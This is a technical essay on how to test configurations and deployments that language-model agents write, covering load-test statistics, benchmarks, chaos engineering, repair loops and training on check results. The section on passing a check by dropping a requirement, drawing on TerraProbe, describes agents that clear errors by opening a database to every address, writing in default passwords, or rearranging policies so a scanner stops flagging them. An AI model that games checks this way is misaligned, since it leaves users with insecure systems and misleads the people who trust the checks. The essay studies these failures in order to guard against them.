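| Verdict | Pass if the run as a whole meets the threshold | Whether each minute has to meet it too |

Whether a run passes can depend on whether the target applies to the whole run or to each minute. Suppose every answer in a ten-minute run is on time except during one minute, when half are late. That makes 6,000 late answers out of 120,000, or exactly 5%, so the run passes as a whole but fails if each minute has to meet the target.

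In *An LLM-Driven Traffic-Control xApp for Dynamic 5G RAN Intents*, Triolo, Valcarenghi and Paolini (2026) specify all five parts for a mobile network in which a language model decides how a base station queues and limits traffic. They measure the delay and packet loss of a stream that imitates a voice call or a game, and the throughput of six downloads that fill the rest of the link. They repeat the 160-second run ten times and divide each run into five-second windows. A window passes only if it meets every limit in the operator's current goal.

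About 91% of windows passed with the best of three small models, and 83% and 82% passed with the other two, even though at least 98.6% of each model's policies had passed an automatic check of their format and permitted values. Some windows failed just after a policy change, while queues drained and downloads adjusted to a new speed, so a test that starts right after a change can fail a configuration that would pass a minute later.

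Language models can write the test scripts too. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, a system in which models test and repair Kubernetes configurations. One of its sample scripts, for the load-testing program k6, simulates ten users for ten seconds and requires 95% of responses to arrive within 500 milliseconds. Each user waits for a response, pauses for a second and then sends the next request. The site therefore receives at most ten requests a second, and the test becomes less demanding as the site slows. If responses take four seconds, the load falls to two requests a second.

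The sample also checks that each answer has the status code for success. In k6, however, a failed check doesn't fail the run unless the script sets a threshold for it, so a server that quickly returned error pages would pass. These settings avoid both problems for the example site:

```js
export const options = {
  scenarios: {
    steady: {
      executor: 'constant-arrival-rate',
      rate: 200,
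      timeUnit: '1s',
      duration: '10m',
      preAllocatedVUs: 400,
    },
  },
  thresholds: {
    http_req_duration: ['p(95)<300'],
    http_req_failed: ['rate<0.01'],
  },
};
```

Here k6 starts 200 requests every second whether or not earlier ones have finished, and the run fails if 1% or more of the requests return errors. The user didn't mention errors, so the 1% is the tester's guess at what the user would tolerate.

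### How many requests are enough

Suppose a tester sends 59 requests and all of them finish within 300 milliseconds. If fewer than 95% of the site's answers were on time, and each request were independent of the others, the chance of this result would be below

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of requests finish on time. Fifty-eight requests would not be quite enough, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 0.051. The confidence level means that the test would pass an inadequate site less than 5% of the time.

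The test is much worse at recognising an adequate site. If 97% of answers are on time, the site meets the requirement, but the chance of 59 punctual answers in a row is only 17%. Sending more requests and allowing a few late answers reduces these false rejects. Each row of this table gives the same 95% confidence:

| Requests | Late answers allowed | Chance that a site with 97% on time passes |
|---|---|---|
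| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |
| 12,000 | 560 | Over 99.9% |

The last row covers one minute at the target load. A run with 580 late answers would stay within the 600 that the target allows, but would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that the site meets the target in general.

All of this assumes that requests are independent, but real requests share a database, a network and a queue, so a query that holds up the database also delays the requests behind it. A site that freezes for ten seconds every two minutes would give about 8% of its answers late. If its requests were independent, it would pass the 59-request test less than 1% of the time. But at 200 requests a second, the 59 requests take only 0.3 seconds and fall entirely between two freezes about 91% of the time, so the site would usually pass.

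Sending the 59 requests at random times during a day, with the full load running in the background, would make them more independent. Another option is to treat each whole run as one observation. Triolo and colleagues calculate their margins of error from the differences between ten separate runs, rather than counting thousands of neighbouring packets as separate evidence.

### Test traffic and real traffic

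Even a long run shows only how the system handles the traffic the tester sent. If the script requests the same page every time, the server may answer from a cache, whereas real visitors request many different pages. A new test database with a few hundred rows fits in memory, while the real one may not. A site that averages 200 requests a second over an hour may receive 600 a second during its busiest minute.

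Short tests can also overstate disk speed. Some AWS disks can temporarily exceed their normal speed by using saved-up credit. For the older general-purpose type at the example's 100 gigabytes, the credit can last about half an hour, so a ten-minute test may never measure the normal speed. The tester can record an existing site's traffic and replay it against a copy of the site with realistic data, but has to guess the traffic pattern for a new site.

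### Benchmarks that test the running system

*CloudEval-YAML* was an early benchmark that tested configurations by running them. It has 337 hand-written problems, mostly for Kubernetes, plus a shortened and a Chinese version of each. For a Kubernetes problem, a script applies the model's file to a small cluster on the local machine and then tests the result. GPT-4 passed 51.5% of the tests, but only 19.8% of its files had the same contents as the reference answer, so most of the working files differed from it. Running all the tests took over ten hours on one machine, compared with 21.9 seconds for the text comparisons. Using a cluster of 64 machines cut the testing time to under 30 minutes.

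*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages at which a deployment can fail. It collects only the configuration files an agent submits and rebuilds the system from them in a fresh environment, so a service the agent started by hand gets no credit. It then checks whether everything builds, whether the services start and stay ready, whether the system behaves correctly, and whether the system respects limits such as a ban on plain-text passwords. In one task, a part a user adds to an inventory must still be there after the database's container is replaced, and the database must refuse a wrong password.

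Seven models each tried 136 tasks, and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, solved 75.0%. Of the 313 failures across all models, 52 occurred at the build stage and 110 at readiness. The other 151 were systems that started and stayed ready, about one in five of the systems that got that far. A check that stopped once the services were ready would have accepted all 151.

A test can also check where programs run and which paths their data takes. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (Su, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave models 90 privacy requests for a made-up hospital system, such as keeping patient records on trusted machines or sending traffic through a particular switch. The system ran on a Kubernetes cluster with an emulated network. After each deployment, a program waited for the system to settle, then checked which machines ran the services and which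 paths the traffic would take.

GPT-4o satisfied 95.6% of the requests. It made no mistakes on the 30 that concerned only where programs run, but failed about a tenth of the 30 that concerned only the network. One cause was a valid routing rule that had no effect. When asked to send all traffic for one machine through a backup switch, GPT-4o named the switch but left out the sources and destinations, so the rule applied to no traffic. The check of the actual paths exposed the error.

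These checks have gaps too. Su and colleagues note that a partial solution can sometimes pass when a request contains overlapping conditions. The results also depend on the labels operators attach to machines and switches. If someone labels a New York server as London, the check will wrongly confirm that patient records on that server stay in London.

### Testing the tests

Whoever writes a behavioural test can misunderstand the requirement or the system. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for configuring network routers, therefore runs its tests on a reference configuration before grading any agent. A language model turns examples from manuals and tutorials into tasks, splits each request into separate requirements, and writes a test for each one. The test runs a diagnostic command on a router and compares the output with the expected result. After people review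 the task, a script builds the network in an emulator running the manufacturers' own router software, applies the reference configuration and runs the tests.

If a test fails on the reference configuration, the model receives the routers' output and revises the test, the reference or the network description. Running the tests on real router software can expose mistakes that the model writing the tests and the agent being tested have in common.

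In one task, an agent had to steer traffic for one address range over a particular link and make a second range unreachable from a router called Eason. The router accepted the command for the second requirement without an error or warning, but that command replaced the setting for the first. The agent discovered this only when it looked at the routes. After the repair, two other routers got replies to all five test messages sent to the second range, and Eason got none.

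The benchmark has 480 tasks, and eight combinations of model and settings produced 3,840 runs. The best combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro with its reasoning mode off, passed 96.1% of the test cases on average but passed every test in only 85.2% of tasks. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which passed 91.4% of the test cases on average but every test in only 65.6% of tasks. The share of tasks that pass every test matters to users because a network that meets three of four requirements doesn't match the request.

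Running a test on a correct configuration can show that the test is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids something, and they acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to places nobody tested. They also don't measure latency.

Ding and colleagues check for lenient tests by adding three submissions that should fail. One leaves the starting files unchanged, another mechanically copies the published specification into configuration files, and the last installs a minimal program that answers on the right port. A task enters the benchmark only if all three fail and the reference solution passes. They added this check because the specifications in early versions contained 58 of the 61 values that the hidden tests looked for, and the copying program solved the pilot tasks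 outright. The minimal program still built and became ready in at least 100 of the 136 final tasks, so readiness is weak evidence that a system works as specified.

They also run a second, differently built solution for nearly every task, to catch tests that accept only one design. Some tests still checked for requirements the agent had never been given. The first version had 63 such checks, many of them about how long a service had to stay stable, and seven remain in the current version.

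For the example database, the equivalent would be to run the login test on the correct configuration, on one with no inbound rule, and on one open to every address. Only the first should pass.

### Forcing a failure

Ordinary traffic doesn't test whether the site "survives the loss of one availability zone", so somebody has to cause the failure deliberately. This practice is called chaos engineering, and ChaosEater automates it for Kubernetes. GPT-4o chooses what to monitor, such as the number of running copies of a service or the response time, and writes a script to check each one. It then makes up a failure scenario and translates the scenario into faults that another program can inject. The scripts run before, during or after the faults, and if one fails, the model edits the configuration and repeats the experiment.

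Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater on two systems, each with a planted weakness. One was a web server configured never to restart after a crash, and the other was an online shop with 29 configuration files and only one copy of its front end. ChaosEater fixed the web server in all five runs and the shop in four of five. A run took 11 minutes and cost $0.21 for the server, compared with 25 minutes and $0.84 for the shop. In the other shop run, the shop passed the tests that the model had written, so the front end was left as a single copy, which would be a false accept for a user who wanted the shop to survive a crash.

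The thresholds are a bigger concern for checking intent, because ChaosEater measures the current system and then sets a threshold that the system already meets. If the example site took 800 milliseconds to answer, the model might set a limit of one second, and the experiment would test whether faults push the site past that limit. To test the intended limit of 300 milliseconds, the threshold has to come from the user's request.

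A test can also measure the wrong quantity. Another sample script counts the copies of a service once a second and requires an exact number. If it expected two, a third copy would make the test fail, although an extra copy does no harm. The script also doesn't check whether the copies work, so it still counts one that keeps crashing.

A test of the zone requirement could go like this:

1. A script writes a numbered row to the database through the site every second and notes which writes the site confirmed.
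2. The tester forces the standby to take over, which RDS allows as part of a reboot, and shuts down every web server in the first zone.
3. The script keeps writing until the site has worked normally for several minutes.
4. The tester compares the confirmed numbers with the rows in the database.

A simulated zone outage measures how long the service is interrupted and whether any confirmed data is lost. The tester has to shut down the web servers in the zone as well as switch the database to another zone. Otherwise, a configuration with all its web servers in one zone would pass, even though losing that zone would take down the whole site. The tester also has to stop AWS from launching replacement servers in the same zone, because AWS couldn't do that in a real outage.

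Even the full test is milder than a real zone failure, when many other customers need replacement machines in the remaining zones at the same moment and there may not be enough. One successful takeover is also weak evidence. By the calculation used for the 59 requests, it gives 95% confidence only that takeovers work at least 5% of the time. Most of the confidence has to come from knowing how the standby works and from AWS's experience with many other databases.

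### What a short test can't observe

In its first hour, a database that keeps backups for one day behaves like one that keeps them for seven. The tester can't observe the difference until a backup is more than a day old, and observing the full seven days takes a week. Checking `backup_retention_period` therefore gives better evidence of retention than an hour of observation. During that hour, though, the tester can restore the first backup to a new database and see whether the rows are there, which the setting can't show.

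Access tests have a similar limit, but it depends on the addresses tried instead of on time, because a failed login from one address doesn't show whether others are blocked. Suppose the database also accepts connections from 10.0.0.0/16, as in the mistake with the reporting tool. A test of ten random IPv4 addresses would include one from that range in about one of every 6,500 runs.

A tester can do better than picking machines at random, for example by trying to log in from a build server on the company's own network, a machine in each neighbouring subnet and one on the public internet. Failed logins from these machines are evidence of restricted access only if a login from a web server succeeds during the same test. Otherwise, the database may be down.

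### When the measurement is wrong

*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that an agent uses to check whether a machine is reachable. The tool looks up the machine's address in a stored list and sends a test message there. If the network has since given that address to another machine, that machine replies and the agent reports that the original one is healthy, without any error appearing.

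They tested how agents cope with such silent faults on a benchmark of problems in running cloud systems, where the agent has to detect, locate or explain what is wrong. In some runs, the tool for reading logs or the tool for reading metrics returned nothing. Their system, RIVA, has one agent that plans and interprets the checks and another that carries them out. It may draw a conclusion only after a set number of different tools have tested the same property:

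| Agent | All tools correct | Logs empty | Metrics empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per conclusion | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a second tool clearly helped. The version that requires only one does no better than the baseline, even though it divides the work between two agents in the same way. This counts against the explanation given by Abuzakuk and colleagues, who attribute most of the gain with correct tools to that division of labour. Requiring a third tool made the agents fail because the benchmark rarely offers three ways to check one thing, so they kept searching until they ran out of steps.

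The results are weaker evidence of how much harm faulty tools do. The baseline's average barely changed, and RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones, which suggests that chance shifts scores by several points in either direction.

In a load test, the measuring machine is a likely source of errors. If it runs short of processing power, it adds delay to every response time and makes a fast site look slow. If k6 runs out of simulated users, it skips requests and the site receives less load than intended. Two of Ding and colleagues' validation runs failed when the host was short of memory and passed when it was idle. Comparing k6's times with those in the load balancer's log would reveal many such problems, since the two are measured largely independently. An empty log should count as a missing measurement, because a broken log reader also reports "no errors found".

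### Passing by accident

A system can pass an accurate load test even though the cause of an earlier failure remains. Suppose the site's main query reads a whole table because the table has no index, and each request uses 0.1 seconds of processor time. At 200 requests a second, the database needs 20 processors. The example's `db.m7g.large` has two, so the site fails its test. An agent might respond by switching to a machine with 64 processors, which passes the test using about a third of its capacity. If the table grows to four times its size, the query needs 80 processors and the site fails again. An index might have cut the work to a few thousandths of a second per request, which the original machine could handle.

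The system did pass with the table as it was that day, but the user is paying for a machine 32 times as large to make up for a missing index. Recording processor use and cost along with response times would reveal this, as would repeating the test with a larger table or a smaller machine.

Sometimes a test passes because it was too easy. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) complains that developers of tools that use language models to diagnose Kubernetes problems tend to report results from real incidents without a comparison in which the model is switched off, so nobody can tell whether the agent helped or the incident was easy. In FDE-Bench, the files for repair tasks scored an average of 0.42 out of 1 before any agent had changed them.

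The tester can apply the same idea to a single configuration by removing the part that should make it pass. If the example site passes its zone test with the standby, it should fail when `multi_az = false` removes the standby. If it passes both times, the injected fault probably never reached the database.

### Changes after the test

A test result describes the system on the day of the test, and both the system and its surroundings change afterwards. Drift occurs when the running resources no longer match the configuration. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of an operator who opens a port during an emergency and forgets to close it. Automatic updates and scaling can also change settings without anyone editing the configuration.

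A new Terraform plan reveals some drift. If somebody had turned off the standby by hand, for example, the plan would include turning it back on. But Terraform doesn't check for resources that it never created. When a configuration defines each security rule as a separate resource, Terraform misses any rule that an operator added in the web console, so the plan can be empty while the database is open to the internet. Repeating the login test from outside would reveal this exposure.

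Performance can deteriorate even if every setting stays the same. In one experiment by Triolo and colleagues, a fixed configuration met its goal until the radio link's capacity fell from about 24 to 11.5 megabits a second, after which only about 40% of the measurement windows passed. When a language model adjusted the configuration as conditions changed, about 88% passed. A growing table or a busier season could also degrade the example site's performance.

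Some tests, such as a login attempt from outside, are safe to repeat on the live site. The load balancer already records how long real visitors wait, which is better evidence than simulated load. Forced failures are riskier, and Kikuta and colleagues restrict ChaosEater to development environments. The owner of the example site could schedule a takeover for a quiet hour and warn the users, or repeat the test on a copy, though the copy may no longer match the original.

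## Combining the checks and letting the agent repair its work

Checking a plan against rules takes seconds, while deploying a configuration and measuring the result can take an hour. Researchers disagree about whether the slower check is worth the wait. Kon and colleagues designed their benchmark, IaC-Eval, to work without deployment, whereas Zhang and colleagues made deployment the central test in theirs, DPIaC-Eval.

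### The case for checking the plan

The argument behind IaC-Eval has four premises:

1. A benchmark has to check a large number of configurations.
2. Deploying even a simple configuration can take minutes to hours.
3. A successful deployment doesn't show that the configuration does what the user wanted.
4. Terraform can compute a plan quickly, and rules written from the request can test that plan for intent.

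Kon and colleagues conclude that the benchmark should test plans against rules and never deploy anything.

Scale and time are valid reasons for a benchmark to skip deployment. With 20 answers to each of 458 tasks, each model produces 9,160 configurations. If every configuration took as long to create as the database in HashiCorp's tutorial, deploying them one after another would take 28 days. Someone with a single configuration would wait less than five minutes, so time is little reason for that person to skip deployment.

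The premise about intent is also true, but it shows only that deployment isn't a sufficient check. It doesn't justify leaving deployment out, because some configurations pass the rules and still fail to deploy. For example, a database with seven days of backups and the made-up size `db.m7g.enormous` passes a rule about backups, but AWS rejects it. Kon and colleagues acknowledge that the plan stage tests only "a limited set of cloud provider-specific requirements".

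### The case for deploying

The argument behind DPIaC-Eval has three premises:

1. A template that can't deploy has no practical value, even if its syntax is perfect.
2. Static tools miss many constraints of the cloud, such as which services a region offers, which identifiers have expired and how services depend on each other.
3. A real deployment exposes these problems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deployability is the "primary measure" of a template's quality.

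The best-supported premise is that static tools miss some deployment failures. A file can name an outdated machine image (the disk copy a new server starts from), pass a linter and then fail in AWS. In the paper's own tests, over 40% of the syntactically correct templates failed to deploy.

The premise about practical value is too strong. A template that fails only because it lacks the name of a login key can be fixed by adding one line. When building their dataset, Zhang and colleagues repaired published templates that had missing values, so those templates were evidently worth something. The weaker premise that someone has to fix an undeployable template before using it is enough to justify a deployment test.

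A configuration must deploy to be useful, but that doesn't make deployability more important than the other requirements. A failed deployment usually produces an error, whereas a database that is open to the internet deploys without one. Only about a quarter of the sampled templates passed Zhang and colleagues' own intent check, which suggests that a deployment test can miss many problems.

Once the overstatement is removed, both sets of premises can be true together:

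| | Passes the backup rule | Fails the backup rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploys** | The correct configuration | Backups kept for one day |
| **Doesn't deploy** | Seven days of backups, made-up machine size | One day of backups, made-up machine size |

Only one configuration passes both checks. Another deploys but violates the rule, and a third passes the rule but fails to deploy, so both checks are needed.

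Some of the disagreement comes from the tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Terraform benchmarks may use only static checks because a failed Terraform deployment is harder to clean up than a failed CloudFormation one. When they tested their own system on IaC-Eval's Terraform tasks, they too checked only syntax.

### Scoring behaviour and intended design separately

*Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, from July 2026, applies both kinds of check to the same outputs. The researchers took three applications, each made of several cooperating programs, and removed their Dockerfiles and Docker Compose files. A Dockerfile describes how to package a program with what it needs, and a Docker Compose file lists the packaged programs to start and the networks and ports they use. GPT Codex 5.3 had to write new files from the remaining source code.

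The researchers tested behaviour by starting each application and sending a request through all its parts. In a voting application, for example, a vote has to travel from a web page through a queue and a background program to a database, and then appear on a results page. They judged the design by manually comparing the generated files with the ones the developers had written.

| Property | Applications with it |
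|---|---|
| Works from end to end | 3 of 3 |
| Builds at the first attempt | 2 of 3 |
| Uses the right ports inside the application | 3 of 3 |
| Includes every supporting service, such as databases | 3 of 3 |
| Separates the programs into different networks | 0 of 3 |
| Keeps back-end ports private | 0 of 2 |
| Serves the front end with a production web server | 0 of 2 |

All three applications passed the behavioural test but departed from the developers' design. In both applications with a separate back end, the generated file opened the back end's port to the host machine, although the developers had meant only the front end to be reachable. The test request took the intended route, so it succeeded whether or not other routes were open.

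The paper explains this pattern convincingly. Source code shows which programs connect to each other, because those connections have to work, but it rarely shows which programs must not connect. The model could therefore infer the connections from the code, but not the prohibitions.

The two checks also disagreed about details that didn't matter. One application's password existed only in the files the researchers had removed, so the model made up a new one and used it consistently. The application worked, but a strict comparison with the developers' files would have rejected it. Another application ran on Java 11 instead of Java 17 without trouble. The researchers therefore sorted the differences by effect rather than counting them all as errors.

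The single build failure came from a version incompatibility, which reading the files can miss. The model chose version 1.85 of the Rust language, which looked reasonable but didn't work with the current release of a library the application used. Changing it to 1.88 fixed the build.

Three applications are too few to estimate how often working systems depart from their intended design. The paper proposes a weighted score for design fidelity but never calculates it. The developers' files are also only a stand-in for a user's intent, since someone trying the application on a laptop might not care about separate networks. The paper suggests giving the model a short specification of the decisions that can't be inferred from the code, but doesn't test whether this would help.

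### How much a second check adds

An invented example shows how the value of a second check depends on which mistakes it catches. Suppose an agent writes 100 configurations, of which 40 are right. The intent rules pass 85% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones:

- right and passed: 40 × 0.85 = 34
- wrong and passed: 60 × 0.20 = 12

Of the 46 configurations that pass the rules, 74% are right. A deployment test then passes 95% of the right configurations and 50% of the wrong ones. If the test's errors are independent of the rules' errors, 32.3 right and 6 wrong configurations remain on average, so 84% of the remaining configurations are right.

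The same result comes from multiplying odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a configuration is right by the rate at which it passes right ones, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones:

(40/60) × (0.85/0.20) × (0.95/0.50) ≈ 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 correspond to 84%. But this multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. The deployment test could pass half of all wrong configurations and still pass anywhere from none to all of the 12 that got past the rules:

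| Of the 12 wrong configurations, number that pass deployment | Share right after both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 6, as expected with independent errors | 84% |
| 9 | 78% |
| 12 | 73% |

When all 12 pass, the second check makes the result slightly worse than the original 74%, because it still rejects a few right configurations.

A static check and a deployment test could both pass a wrong configuration if the same misreading shaped them. Suppose the user wants the database open to "only our web servers", and a model takes this to mean "only machines on our network". It writes a static rule that accepts any private address, and a deployment test that tries to log in from the public internet and passes if the login fails. A configuration that opens the database to the whole office passes both.

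A tester can measure how much a second check adds by planting faults and counting those that only the second check catches. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (Fagbola, 2026) reports such an experiment on banking software that can run as nine services or as three. Built-in checks caught 10 of the 16 planted faults, behavioural tests caught another five, and both missed the remaining one.

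The behavioural tests caught five of the six faults that the built-in checks had missed. One start-up check, for example, requires each module to name the component that keeps one bank's data separate from another's, but doesn't confirm that the component is running. The experiment covers one platform in an emulated version of AWS, and people wrote the software, so the ratio may not hold for configurations written by language models.

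### What a repair loop changes

In a repair loop, the agent receives a check's error messages and tries again. Jouini's results for GPT-4o with documentation tools show the effect on 186 tasks:

| Result | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed `validate` | 27 | 8 |
| Failed `plan` | 19 | 7 |
| Failed intent rules | 9 | 14 |
| Passed everything | 131 (70.4%) | 157 (84.4%) |

Repair clearly helped, even though more configurations failed the intent rules. With one attempt, 140 configurations reached the rules, and 94% of them passed. With repair, 171 reached them, and 92% passed. There were more rule failures mostly because repair got more files through the earlier checks, and many of the extra failures came from faulty rules.

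These figures also show what repair did not do. It produced many more configurations that passed, but a configuration that reached the rules was no more likely to satisfy them. The invented example gives a similar result. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 34% chance of being right and passing the rules, a 12% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 54% chance of failing. If the agent stops at its first pass, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give:

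- right and passed: 34 × (1 − 0.54⁴) / 0.46 ≈ 68
- wrong and passed: 12 × (1 − 0.54⁴) / 0.46 ≈ 24

The number of passes doubles from 46 to about 92, but the share that are correct stays at 74%, so the user receives twice as many bad configurations as well as good ones. In a real retry, unlike a fresh attempt, the agent has seen the error message, which can help it fix the real problem or find a way around the check.

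Most of the benefit of repair comes in the early rounds. GPT-4o passed 83% of Jouini's tasks within two attempts, while 16% used up all four. *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) had already found that each round helps less than the one before until the loop stops helping. Chauhan found that this happens after about five rounds and saw the same pattern when models repaired security findings.

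One reason is that an error message often identifies the mistake but not the correction. Terraform may report an unexpected attribute, but the agent still has to supply the correct name. Of the 69 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B still failed after repair, 27 failed because of made-up attributes. GPT-4o had only two such failures left. When a model can't supply the correct name, looking up the documentation is more useful than another retry.

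The form of the feedback matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' system, naming only the failed stage brought a moderate improvement, and including the full error message brought a much larger one. With Claude 3.5, the system needed an average of 4.55 attempts to produce a deployable template when it kept the whole conversation, compared with 5.41 when the model received only its latest file and error. Without the history, the model often brought back mistakes it had already fixed.

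The repair loop may stall because the agent lacks information that only the user has, such as which existing network to use. More attempts then encourage the agent to invent an answer. An agent that asks the user after two or three failures with the same error message would avoid this, and few of the repairs it gave up on would have succeeded with more attempts.

### Passing a check by dropping a requirement

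A repair loop accepts any change that makes the error go away. Suppose the example database has no inbound rule, so a login test from a web server fails. The agent could correctly allow traffic from the web servers' security group, or it could open port 5432 to every address. The login test passes either way, but the second repair violates the request, which allowed only the web servers to connect.

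Similar shortcuts exist for most checks. An agent can get past a missing-password error by writing a default password into the file, or remove a standby that makes the deployment exceed the test's time limit. It can do this without intending to deceive, because it edits the file to meet the one requirement in the error message.

*TerraProbe* tries to measure how often this happens with security repairs. In each task, three older models received a Terraform file and one scanner finding to fix. Human annotators examined the repairs for which Terraform could compare plans from before and after. For each model, they judged that eight to ten of the 14 repairs to real-world files had cleared the finding but left the flaw. They found no such cases among each model's 23 repairs to files with planted defects.

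The study describes a plausible failure, but the reported rate doesn't establish how common it is. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, nine of the ten cases involved a single scanner rule. The paper describes it as a rule against policies that grant access to every resource, and reports that the model rearranged the policy until the scanner no longer detected the grant. However, the rule's identifier, CKV2_AWS_11, refers to a check for network traffic logs in Checkov's catalogue, so those nine judgements need rechecking. The annotators also examined 31 repairs to real-world files that could be planned only with extra set-up, and found no such cases.

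The agent should not be able to edit the rules or tests used to check its work. Every check should run again after every repair, including those that passed before, because an edit that fixes a login can violate a prohibition. A program can compare the plans before and after the repair and flag any change unrelated to the error. For example, someone should investigate if the error concerned a security group but the new plan also turns off the standby.

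Khan and colleagues build a related safeguard into their system of cooperating agents. One agent turns the request into a structured list of resources, connections and requirements, and another writes the Terraform file from it. A program then converts the file back into a list and compares it with the original, so it should detect a missing database. This checks the file against the first agent's interpretation of the request, which may be wrong. The system's benchmark scores can't show how well the safeguard works, because the caption of the main results table labels them "placeholder values".

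### Training on the results of checks

A repair loop uses a check's results to improve one configuration. Training uses them to change the model, so a flaw in the check can affect every configuration the model writes afterwards.

The main example for Terraform is TerraFormer, a system that Jana and colleagues presented in January 2026. They collected configurations, many of them faulty, from public repositories and ran `terraform validate`, `terraform plan` and policy rules on them. A large model used the error messages to repair the configurations that failed. They then derived matching requests and rules from the resulting configurations, which gave them about 152,000 examples of writing a configuration and 52,000 of changing an existing one.

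They then trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate the examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and were rewarded for how well those answers did on the three checks. Jana and colleagues ruled out real deployment partly because it is slow and partly because a bare success or failure gives a model little to learn from.

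The training improved correctness by 15.94% on IaC-Eval and by 11.65% and 19.60% on the researchers' own two test sets. TerraFormer beat much larger models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, on both of the researchers' test sets, but came third on IaC-Eval. The IaC-Eval result is more informative because other people wrote its requests and rules. TerraFormer may have ranked higher on the researchers' test sets partly because it had trained on similar requests and rules, produced by the same process.

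Two features of the training limit what a model can learn from it. Jana and colleagues count a configuration as deployable if it passes `terraform plan`, so a model receives full credit for a made-up machine size that AWS would reject. The requests and rules also come from finished configurations. If a configuration keeps backups for one day, the request and rule may both specify one day. That example is consistent, but it can't teach the model what a person who never mentioned backups would have wanted. In a survey, cloud experts supported the overall quality of a sample of the examples.

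Chauhan adds that TerraFormer's checks do not test whether a change breaks something that worked before (regression analysis). This matters most when the model edits an existing system.

### Keeping some tests unseen

*TerraProbe* links misleading repairs to earlier research on automatic program repair, where fixes often passed the available tests without meeting the program's specification. The usual defence is to judge a fix with tests that were not used to produce it.

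In Jouini's study, an optimiser rewrote the instructions for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B after GPT-5.4 analysed the model's errors, and the pass rate rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. That score covers all 186 tasks in the benchmark, apparently including the 124 that the optimiser used for training. Some of the gain may therefore come from instructions that help only with those 124 tasks.

The new instructions include both kinds of lesson. One says that passwords for a certain AWS service must have 16 to 128 characters, which is useful in any configuration. Another says that a database on Lightsail, AWS's simplified hosting service, requires the setting `postgres_12`. Lightsail also offers MySQL, so an agent that followed this instruction would give a MySQL user the wrong database. Testing on a set of new tasks that included a MySQL request would expose the error.

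For a single request, the tester can show the agent one test of each requirement and hold back another:

| Requirement | Test the agent sees | Test held back |
|---|---|---|
| Only the web servers can connect | Login from a web server succeeds | Login from a build server fails |
| Backups kept seven days | The retention period is 7 | The first backup restores with its rows intact |
| 95% of requests within 300 ms | Load test on the front page | Load test on a mixture of pages |

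The agent should still know every requirement. Hiding a requirement leads to false rejects, as in Jouini's benchmark, where rules required resource names that the request never gave. In the table, the request states what the held-back tests measure, and only the specific measurement is new to the agent.

A held-back test stops being independent once the agent receives its error message. Even a bare "failed" reveals something about the test if the agent can submit many times. To limit this, the tester can wait until the agent has finished before running these tests, and write new ones if the agent has to go back to work. It is unclear how much this helps with infrastructure, since the argument is based mainly on experience with other software.

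### An order for the checks

If a configuration has to pass every check and nobody repairs it in between, the order of the checks affects how long checking takes but not which configurations get through. Suppose the rules in the invented example take five seconds per configuration and the deployment test takes ten minutes. Running the rules first leaves 46 configurations to deploy and takes just under eight hours in total, while deploying all 100 first takes nearly 17 hours.

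In general, the check that takes the least time per rejected configuration should run first. The rules take 5 seconds per configuration and reject 54% of them, so they take about nine seconds per rejection (5 / 0.54). The deployment test rejects 32 of the 100 and takes about half an hour per rejection.

Safety can override this calculation. A test deployment with an open port is exposed to the internet while it runs, and an oversized machine costs money from the moment it starts. Checks for these problems belong before deployment even if they rarely reject anything. Khan and colleagues use a similar order, checking the schema first, then policy rules and estimated cost, and deploying last.

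For the example database, the full sequence could be:

1. **Write the rules and tests from the request**, before the configuration exists, and confirm the important outcomes with the user. The agent can't then copy its own mistakes into the checks.
2. **Run `terraform validate`.** It takes seconds and catches most made-up attributes.
3. **Run `terraform plan`.** The later static checks need the plan, and it shows whether Terraform would delete or replace anything.
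4. **Test the plan against the intent rules, search for forbidden connections and estimate the cost.** These checks can reject a dangerous or expensive configuration before it exists.
5. **Ask a language-model judge for objections.** It may notice something that no rule covers.
6. **Deploy to a separate account**, read the settings back and compute a second plan. This catches values that AWS rejects or chooses itself.
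7. **Measure the running system.** Login tests come first because they take seconds, followed by the load test and the forced takeover.
8. **Run the held-back tests** once the agent has stopped making changes.
9. **Compute a new plan against the live account and apply it.** The live account may contain resources that the test account did not.

After any repair, the sequence should restart at `terraform validate`, since repeating the static checks costs little.

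Not every request needs all nine steps. The owner of a hobby site could reasonably stop testing after the plan checks and apply the result, since a mistake would be easy to fix. A database with customer records justifies the deployment and the forced takeover. For any system that holds data, a person should approve the final plan if it deletes or replaces a resource, because a repair loop can't bring back a deleted database.
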